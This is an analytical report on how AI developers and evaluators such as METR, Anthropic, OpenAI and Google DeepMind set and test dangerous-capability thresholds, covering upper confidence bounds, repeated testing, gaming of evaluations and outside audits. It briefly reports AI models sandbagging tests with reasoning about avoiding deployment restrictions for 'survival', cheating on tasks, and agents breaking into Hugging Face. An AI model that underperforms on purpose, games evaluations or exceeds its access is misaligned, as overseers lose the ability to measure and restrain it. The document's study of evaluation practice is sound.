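The bound held for every public OpenAI model that METR measured in time to test it. METR also meant the bound to cover OpenAI's internal models, and whether it held for those is much less clear. Under METR's 60-day allowance, a model released in late June might have had an equally capable internal predecessor in late April. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If OpenAI had a model as capable as Sol in April, the bound held under METR's usual scoring of Sol's cheating but failed under both alternatives. METR considers none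 of the three results robust.

Models from other developers are only indirect evidence, because METR projected the growth of OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 11 h 59 min in February 2026, which is below the projected April bound of 13 h 25 min, but the bound for February would have been lower. In April, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so a regulator who had applied the April bound to the whole industry would probably have been wrong within the forecast period. It is impossible to tell whether a bound adjusted to the new suite would have held, because METR cannot reliably distinguish 16 hours from 20.

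METR would have had the same difficulty detecting a breach of its own ceiling. In November it had checked how long a horizon the old suite could measure by constructing a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 h 35 min without the faulty tasks. By February 2026, METR (2026) was calling even the new suite "nearly saturated". A forecast beyond the longest measurable horizon is hard to disprove, so developers who want to check one need longer tasks before the forecast date.

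### One success for a 97.5% bound

A sound 97.5% bound holds 39 times out of 40, so one success is expected. That success is weak evidence that the method works, because a method whose bounds hold only half the time would also pass one test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the bounds hold at least 97.5% of the time, METR would need 119 independent forecasts without a failure, which would take about 60 years at two forecasts a year. The three models in the table are not three independent tests, because they come from one developer and METR measured them on the same tasks.

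A failure would have been more informative, because it should happen only once in 40 forecasts. Forecasters can learn faster if they publish the median as well as the upper bound. If the medians were accurate, ten independent results in a row would land above them only about once in 1,000 times. After such a run, forecasters would know that their forecasts were too low, long before they had enough results to test the 97.5% claim itself.

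### Breaks in the trend

The 97.5% applies only if past growth continues. Resampling tasks shows how uncertain the past growth rate is, but the projection from each resample still uses a constant growth rate. METR said that it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an exceptionally large increase in computing power, and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

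Suppose there is a 10% chance of a break in the trend large enough to carry a model past the bound within six months. The total chance of exceeding the bound is then 10% plus 2.5% of the remaining 90%, or about 12%. That is about five times the stated risk, and most of it comes from the possible break, which the calculation leaves out. Raising the percentile from 97.5 to 99.9 would only reduce the total to just over 10%.

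A model could pass 20 hours within six months without an extreme break in the trend. Starting from 2 h 42 min, horizons would have to double every two months, twice as fast as the four-month trend. The growth rate has already roughly doubled once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, puts growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024. A projection that used the old rate for the first year of faster growth would have been less than a third of the actual horizon.

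Trends can also slow down. The same post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If a developer's forecast left out such a slowdown, it would be too high, and the developer would build safeguards earlier than necessary. Building them too early usually does less harm than building them too late, which is a reason to project from the faster of two plausible trends when the forecast only triggers preparation.

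Developers know about some breaks in the trend in advance, because they plan their own large training runs. METR wants future forecasts to draw on those plans and to be paired with systems that detect a break early. Forecasting over a shorter period also reduces the error a break can cause. Over six months, a three-month doubling time gives a time horizon 2.2 times as long as a seven-month doubling time does, but over two months it gives one only 30% longer. A developer could therefore renew its forecast every two months, but this would help little if its safeguards took six months to build.

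## How developers and governments have acted under uncertainty

Companies have restricted several models without showing that the models were dangerous. In each case, the company wrote that it could not rule out a dangerous level of capability, which is an upper-bound rule expressed in words. No company stated a confidence level or gave a value of U as the basis for its decision, so staff had to judge how much evidence was enough to rule out that level.

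### Claude Opus 4 and an uplift of 2.53

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards if a model reached that level. It also put the burden of proof on the company by requiring the safeguards if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that level.

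Anthropic used rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model is below the capability level, and harder rule-in tests, where a high score shows that it has reached the level. Two long virology tasks served both purposes. A score under 50% ruled the level out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and anything between required more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on the two tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, scored 55% and 64%.

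Anthropic came closest to using an upper bound in a trial of bioweapons planning. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5.

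A rule that compared only the point estimates with a limit of 2.8 would have cleared both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4, because it considered Opus 4 too close to the limit to rule out that it had reached the dangerous level.

An upper-bound rule would probably have led to the same two decisions. Anthropic reported the three average scores with margins of 11 to 13 points. The table shows approximate one-sided 95% upper bounds on the uplift under three possible interpretations of those margins.

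| Meaning of the margin | U for Opus 4 | U for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine people | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 4.0 | 2.77 |
| Standard error of the average | 6.4 | 4.4 |

With a threshold of 2.8, the rule restricts Opus 4 on all three readings and clears Sonnet 4 on two. With a threshold of 5, it would also clear Opus 4 on two readings. Anthropic was therefore cautious mainly in choosing the lower threshold.

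Anthropic was less strict about the virology tasks. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both, so neither task ruled the level out. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in threshold, which is the standard a lower-bound rule would use. It also had other evidence, including the uplift trial and Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4. The decision may well have been right, but Anthropic reached it by weighing conflicting tests rather than by applying a published formula.

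Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Opus 4. Separate language models check users' messages and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic can exempt customers it has vetted. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, protect the weights from theft.

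Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company was not certain Claude Opus 4 posed a severe bioweapons risk but had not ruled it out (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, questioned whether tests like Anthropic's measure the risk of amateurs developing bioweapons. Anthropic had acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. The company said it might remove the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It does not appear to have published a final conclusion, and it later still described the decision to apply the safeguards as precautionary.

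### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small gains

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and write research reports. The company treated the agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices the meaningful help that defines this level (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

The tests showed no clear jump. On questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had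 also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model compared with it.

OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small improvements. Its previous models were already close to High, and although each recent gain looked minor, such gains could together take a model past the threshold. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before. Suppose each new model gains 2 points on a test with a standard error of 2 points. No single gain can be distinguished from chance, but after five models the total gain is 10 points, about three and a half times the standard error of the difference. Comparing every model with the same fixed threshold avoids this problem.

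OpenAI published 95% intervals for some of its tests, but warned that they could be too narrow because it had resampled the model's attempts but not the problems. It also called its results a lower bound on what the model could do. These warnings are reasons for caution, but they don't establish how much caution is needed.

As a precaution, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on research that could also be used to make them. Two automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second monitor caught 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted that these safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

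According to Fortune (2025), one person at OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the classification as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the system card, called the security standard that OpenAI's High level requires vague, and said that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

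### GPT-5.3-Codex and three necessary tests

OpenAI was more explicit about its reasoning in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each skill, with a "canary" threshold. A model had to pass all three tests to be High, but passing them did not prove that it was. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model was High.

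The three tests work well for ruling the level out and poorly for confirming it. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and all dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones pass all three tests. A model that fails any test is then certainly harmless. One that passes all three has a 45% chance of being dangerous, so a rule based on a 95% credible bound would restrict it.

OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI may have based that judgment on CVE-Bench, the test it associates with consistency, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the 3-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 4.5 points even if all 102 attempts were independent. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better on simulated network attacks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios at least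 once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

Irregular, an outside security company, did not find the same improvement. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex three sets of challenges, and the model did no better on any of them than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general-purpose model. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular ran the models with different software, which weakens the comparison. Even so, a developer that required consistent evidence of danger would have had a reason not to restrict GPT-5.3-Codex.

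In its biology tests for the same model, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses may know the answer. This raises the measured score, which suits an upper bound well. METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure has the opposite effect.

Any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities, subject to monitoring. People who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity to keep access, and OpenAI routed some high-risk requests to a weaker model. A month later, OpenAI applied High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

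OpenAI said in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card only that it could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity. Chief executive Sam Altman left out that qualification when he wrote on X that the model was the company's first that "hits" High for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. His claim would normally require evidence that even the lower bound on the model's capability reaches the High threshold.

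### Astra, from 7 August to 1 September 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the only case here in which a company later confirmed the level it had been unable to rule out. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is above High. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

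OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

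OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

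If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls. The case is good evidence for acting early, although the suspected capability was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both developments as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place.

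Confirmation did not prevent release because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

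One confirmed case is far too few to estimate how often such precautions are false alarms. Companies also have little reason to find out, because once the safeguards are running and a stronger model is on the way, proving the old one harmless would cost money and change almost nothing.

### Alerts below the critical level

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each level it sets a separate trigger, called an alert threshold. Google DeepMind explained in 2025 that this threshold is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version of its policy, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Reaching an alert threshold led to a response plan but did not automatically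 restrict the model.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level should cover the progress expected between tests. If the critical level were a time horizon of 20 hours, horizons doubled every four months and the developer tested every three months, the alert threshold would have to be about 12 hours. That gap allows for growth but not for errors in the test. A developer that wants to cover both can compare the upper confidence bound, U, with the alert threshold, unless it has already widened the gap to allow for measurement error.

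Google's models have set off such alerts at least twice. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for giving significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Decoder described this as crossing "a critical threshold", although the alert threshold is deliberately below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

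An alert gives staff time to prepare, and a false one does little harm. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards during ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 revision, concludes that the policy still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. An alert does little to constrain a company that decides for itself where to set it, whether a model has reached it and what to do next.

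### One trigger or several

The restrictions in these cases impose very different burdens. Stronger security and monitoring mainly add expense and inconvenience for the developer. Blocking certain uses also affects legitimate researchers, limiting access affects everyone outside the approved group, and delay affects every user. Under the earlier cost formula, less burdensome restrictions call for higher confidence levels, so a single trigger for all four would start the least burdensome too late or the most burdensome too early.

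To take an example with invented figures, suppose a model past the line would do $1 billion of harm without restrictions. A developer considers four measures in order of cost, each of which prevents part of the harm that the earlier ones leave. A measure is worthwhile if it costs no more than the harm it prevents multiplied by q, the probability that the model is past the line.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if past the line | Worthwhile when q is at least | Matching credible bound |
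|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security and monitoring | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Blocked uses | $10 million | $250 million | 4% | 96% |
| Vetted users only | $50 million | $150 million | 33% | 67% |
| One month's delay | $60 million | $100 million | 60% | 40% |

If q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 5%, the first two measures cost $11 million and prevent an expected $37.5 million of harm. A single trigger at the 95% bound would impose all four measures, which cost $121 million and prevent an expected $50 million of harm. But if the developer waited until all four were worthwhile, it would leave a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous without even basic monitoring.

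Developers have reason to start security early, both because of its low cost and because they cannot recall stolen weights. Delay needs stronger evidence, unless the other safeguards are not ready or the developer plans to publish the weights. In either case, the first three measures offer little protection, so delay prevents much more harm and is worthwhile at a lower q.

There are still good arguments for a single trigger. Outsiders can check one more easily, and a company with four triggers could keep finding reasons to stop at the least burdensome restrictions. The 99.8% bound also depends on the poorly measured far tail of the distribution. A workable compromise would be two published triggers, an early one for security, monitoring and blocked uses, and a later one for limited access and delay. OpenAI came close to this with Astra. It tightened internal controls on 7 August and announced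 the limits on access after confirming the level.

### When a developer can no longer rule a level out

A test can rule out a capability only while models still score below its threshold. For one set of virology questions, Anthropic set the threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded that score, although Anthropic considered the model far enough below the ASL-3 level. Anthropic therefore described the test as saturated. The test could not show that Opus 4, or a stronger successor, was below that level.

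Sandbagging makes a score below the rule-out threshold harder to trust. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally sandbagged on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

Ruling out dangerous levels of AI research ability is just as difficult. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex, it ruled out its High level for self-improvement, which is the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. One of its two tests had 20 problems, each of which had taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. Even if a model solved none of them, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 14%. METR's later evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had only five tasks.

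A developer whose tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can build harder tests, treat every new model as having crossed it, or change its policy. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the revised policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk assessments, which Anthropic publishes regularly. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, even though the model had probably crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That conclusion depended on judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

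The revision also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer also covered the change, in *The end of voluntary pauses*. The argument for the exception is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead.

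An overall assessment can include evidence that a pass-or-fail test leaves out, such as how well the safeguards work. It is a reasonable replacement for tests that every new model passes. But under the old policy, failing to rule out a level had a fixed consequence, and readers could check whether Anthropic had followed through. Now the company both interprets the evidence and decides what follows from it. The exception for competitors makes the commitment weakest when several companies are closely matched, which is when each has the most reason to hurry.

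### Whether precaution becomes routine

Critics of precaution can point out that OpenAI's exception quickly became the norm. In July 2025, OpenAI explained at length why it was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence. The next month, it used almost the same words for GPT-5. By February 2026, it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". If every new model gets the same label, users can't use it to judge which one is more dangerous, and staff may stop taking it seriously.

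Some of this is unavoidable, because a developer that cannot clear one model cannot clear its successors if each is more capable than the last and the tests don't improve. The safeguards also still work when people have come to expect them. OpenAI kept strengthening its cyber safeguards after first applying them, and the refusal rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest progress, at least on OpenAI's own tests.

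Companies have not restricted every model they tested. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards. OpenAI classified GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as below High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical.

The more serious problem is that routine precaution discourages testing. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for one if it will apply the same safeguards whatever the result. Harmless models may then remain restricted indefinitely, and nobody learns whether the safeguards are strict enough for the dangerous ones. A developer could limit this problem by stating, when it applies a precaution, what test result would lead it to lift the precaution and by what date it will run the test. For Opus 4, Anthropic described such a result only loosely and set no date for the test.

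### US restrictions without a published line

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but published no measurable threshold for either model. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials believed that the models were past a dangerous level or only that they could not rule it out, and neither company can work out from the public record which test result would have avoided the restriction. OpenAI also relies on judgement when it assesses its own models, but it publishes the definition of each level and much of the evidence, so critics can dispute its conclusions. No US standard with a measurable threshold appears to have followed the restrictions.

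A government may have good reason to keep some details secret, since a precise threshold for biological weapons could help an attacker. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for this reason, but shares its complete assessment with the outside organisations that test its models. Officials could similarly show the threshold and the test results to the affected developer and an independent auditor. They could still publish the confidence level, which would show how cautious the government meant to be without helping anyone build a weapon.

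## Repeated testing, gaming and who computes the bound

A developer that applies an upper-bound rule to its own model usually also decides how many tests to run and which results to count. The 5% limit on misses holds only for a single test. A model exactly at the threshold passes a one-sided 95% test 5% of the time, but if the developer runs five independent tests and counts only the best result, the model passes 22.6% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

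The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the five tests. Each test uses a 99% bound, which keeps the total just under 5%. To stay below a 10% line, a test with no successes then needs 44 attempts instead of 29.

Pooling the results is usually better. Five tests of 29 attempts become one test of 145, in which a model can succeed up to eight times without being restricted under the exact method. The pooled test fails to restrict 4% of models whose true success rate is at the line, and it restricts only about 3% of harmless models with a true rate of 3%. If the developer ran five separate tests of 44 attempts and released the model after any test with no successes, it would restrict 22% of those harmless models, despite using 75 more attempts.

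Stopping early causes the same problem. Each of the earlier plans (29 attempts with no successes, 46 with one, 61 with two or 89 with four) misses at most 5% of models at the line when used alone. A tester who checks the results at all four points and stops as soon as the model passes misses 11%. With no limit on attempts, a tester who kept checking would eventually clear every model at the line, because chance would make each model's record look good enough.

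A tester who wants to check four times can allow a 1.25% chance of a miss at each check. The earliest a model can then pass is after 42 attempts with no successes. The tester can stop early to *restrict* a model without this correction if further attempts can't change the result. For example, if a plan allows four successes in 100 attempts, the tester can stop at the fifth success, which a model at the line reaches after about 50 attempts on average.

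### False alarms across twelve domains

Developers test for danger in several domains, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In the earlier plan of 100 attempts with four successes allowed, a model with a true rate of 3% had an 18% chance of a false alarm. Across twelve independent domains with that same chance, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 91%.

The usual correction for repeated testing makes each test less likely to raise an alarm. Here, that means allowing a model more successes before restricting it, which also lets through more models that are dangerous.

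| Attempts per domain | Successes allowed | Miss in one domain, true rate 10% | Any false alarm in twelve, true rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 91% |
| 100 | 7 | 21% | 12% |
| 167 | 10 | 4.8% | 14% |

Allowing seven successes reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more than the promised 5% of models at the threshold. The developer can stay within that 5% limit and still have few false alarms only by testing more, in this case about two thirds more.

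Scientists correct for false alarms because they don't want to announce discoveries that are due to chance. A developer worried about missing a dangerous model has less reason to do so. If an alarm in any domain restricts the whole model, a model that is dangerous only in biology avoids restriction only if it passes the biology test, so adding tests in other domains doesn't raise the risk of missing it. The developer can also make false alarms less disruptive by restricting the model only in the domain that raised the alarm. But then a model at the threshold in all twelve domains has up to a 46% chance of avoiding at least one restriction that it should have.

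### Changing U without changing the model

A developer can also run one test and analyse it in several ways. Each choice in the table has more than one defensible answer.

| Choice | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 on the old and new suites | U is 20 h 25 min or 12 h 9 min |
| Interval method | 5 successes in 100 attempts | U is anywhere from 8.6% to 10.2% |
| Scoring of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure or discarded | U is 40 hours or 11,400 hours |
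| Computing budget | FrontierMath with 1 million or 10 million tokens | average score rises by 11.7 points |
| Outliers | ordinary or geometric mean of human times | average times differ by about 25% |

METR uses the geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less weight than the ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean would make tasks look longer and so raise the models' time horizons.

Several reasonable analysis choices can together change an estimate substantially. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) left out the public tasks, corrected for noise in the human times and allowed for occasional failures on very easy tasks. Together, these changes cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 h 59 min to 5 h 9 min. A developer free to choose its analysis after seeing the results could therefore have cut the estimate by 57%. METR published the whole range, so readers could see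 how much the estimate depended on these choices.

### What the rule rewards

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer benefits from testing more, but the easiest tests to add are often the least informative. Adding near-duplicates of tasks that the model fails, for example, lowers U if the formula treats them as independent.

A developer can also lower U by adding tasks that are too hard. Suppose a model succeeds at 12 of 100 relevant tasks, so U is about 19%. If the developer adds 100 tasks that no current model can do, the result becomes 12 successes in 200, U falls to about 9.6%, and the model passes.

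Adding many short tasks that the model always passes can have a similar effect on METR's scale. It should make the fitted curve steeper, which lowers a strong model's 50% horizon and usually narrows the interval. But when METR simulated perfect results on short tasks, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A regulator could therefore make this trick less useful by setting a separate threshold for each horizon.

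A developer could also lower U by training its model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the test, while leaving the ability available to anyone who asks differently. This has the same effect as sandbagging by the model itself, except that the developer intends it.

Critics have described how a developer could game METR's chart. During 2025, the horizons of the leading models were mostly between one and four hours. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, many of them about hacking or machine learning, and descriptions of the tasks were public. A developer could buy or generate training material on the same topics, and with so few tasks, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The critics did not accuse companies of doing this to improve their results on the chart, since companies want those skills in their products anyway.

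A developer trying to stay below a line would want its model to fail one or two more of those tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, is an example of how much a few failures can matter. It succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, but at none of those that take two to four hours. There were only about six of these longer tasks, mostly hacking challenges, and the model's estimated horizon was 59 minutes. One suggested explanation is that Anthropic was holding back on hacking skills for safety reasons. If so, sensible caution about one danger lowered a measure of general ability, even though nobody was trying to game it.

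METR accepts part of this criticism. Developers can train models on any task that a program can mark, so a test has to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability. METR also tends to write tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. Its main defence is that the long-run growth rate matters more than the exact horizon of any one model, and a METR employee has pointed out that other curves give the same exponential trend. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it doesn't help an upper-bound rule, which has to decide about one model at a time.

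### When a new test clears a restricted model

With a 16-hour line, the task suite that METR introduced in January would have cleared Opus 4.5, which the old suite would have restricted.

The argument for then ending the restriction is strong. The rule restricted the model because the evidence was too weak to clear it, and the evidence has since improved. If better tests could never lift a restriction, developers would have little reason to pay for them.

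But a developer that can keep testing until its model passes is again counting the best of several results. Suppose it re-tests a restricted model every three months with 100 fresh attempts and a 10% line, and lifts the restriction the first time the model passes. Over three years, a model whose true rate is exactly 10% has a 25% chance of having its restriction lifted. The developer can reduce that chance by setting a lower line for lifting the restriction than for imposing it. The table compares a single line at 10% with a rule that imposes the restriction at 10% and lifts it only when U is below 8%.

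| | Single line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Successes allowed when re-testing | 4 | 3 |
| Model at the line, freed within twelve re-tests | 25% | 9% |
| Harmless model (true rate 3%), freed within two re-tests | 97% | 88% |

Two lines also keep a model from moving in and out of restriction when U changes slightly, as with the one-hour difference between METR's published bounds for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. Customers and security staff could not plan around a restriction that depended on such small differences.

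The drawback is unequal treatment. If two companies' models both have a U of 9%, only the one with an earlier bad result is restricted. That is easier to defend when the earlier result was sound, because it is still evidence. Pooling old and new results would use that evidence without a second threshold, provided that the tests measure the same thing.

When the earlier test was faulty, its result should not count. After METR corrected its fitting program in March, for example, a regulator would have had good reason to recalculate every U. The regulator would have to apply the correction to all models, including any whose U rose above the line as a result, because otherwise developers would look for errors only in results they disliked.

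### Fixing the analysis beforehand

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should agree on thresholds while designing a test, not during the assessment. A threshold should be convenient to measure and closely related to the threat, and experts who see the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed it. In one of their examples, a model reaches the threshold when its code spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

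An upper-bound rule needs a test plan as well as a threshold. Before testing, the developer should record the tasks, the number of attempts, when testers may stop, the computing budget, the confidence level and the formula for the upper bound, U. The plan should also state how testers will handle cheating and faulty tasks.

A fixed plan prevents a developer from choosing the most convenient analysis, but the planned analysis can still be poor. Under its usual rule, METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, which gave the lowest upper bound of the three scorings. For cases like this, a plan could require testers to calculate U under each reasonable scoring and use the highest. That would restrict a larger number of harmless models, but it would give developers a reason to make cheating rarer or tests harder to exploit.

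The developer should also report every run, including abandoned runs and tests of earlier versions of the model. A reader who sees one passing result cannot correct for four failed ones they don't know about.

Secret tasks make it harder to train a model for the test. Gekker and colleagues recommend new tasks, or old ones changed so much that recognising them is harder than solving them, but they admit that this is difficult to check in practice. In one hacking challenge they describe, a model wrote out a command and its correct output without running the command, evidently because the challenge had been in its training data. Under an upper-bound rule, such memorisation causes false alarms, and secrecy mainly guards against a developer that trains its model to fail.

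Gekker and colleagues also want tests to overlap, so that one unexpected failure or lucky success doesn't decide the result. They warn that neither one excellent task nor many poor ones are usually enough. A regulator could require a minimum number of unrelated task families to stop developers from narrowing the interval with near-duplicate tasks.

Outsiders cannot judge secret tasks, so someone other than the developer has to hold them and confirm that they are fair.

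### The case for an outside body

If an outside body chose the analysis and computed U, the company with a product to sell would no longer control the result. Companies' own checks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some policies had weakened over time without clear justification. The review scored written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

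Outside evaluation is also uneven. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for AI self-improvement. Two months later, METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for self-improvement and concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold.

That assessment also shows how an outside evaluator depends on the developer. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without safeguards and access to the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat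 the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR also had to rely on OpenAI for some of the evidence, because its own three estimates of Sol's horizon were too uncertain to use. It based its conclusion instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. For Opus 4.6, METR relied on Anthropic's assurance that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and could add only simple checks for memorised answers. An outside body that computes U from a developer's data does the calculation independently but still depends on the developer for the evidence.

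Money and staff for testing are also scarce. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It used them on a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. METR also warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure new models late or skip them. Under an upper-bound rule, an unmeasured model has no U, so the rule has to specify whether the model waits for a test or is left unrestricted. If it waits, the evaluator's staffing can delay a release, but leaving it unrestricted benefits the developer when the evaluator is busy.

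### What the 2026 audit laws check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the strictest of the new American audit laws, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking.

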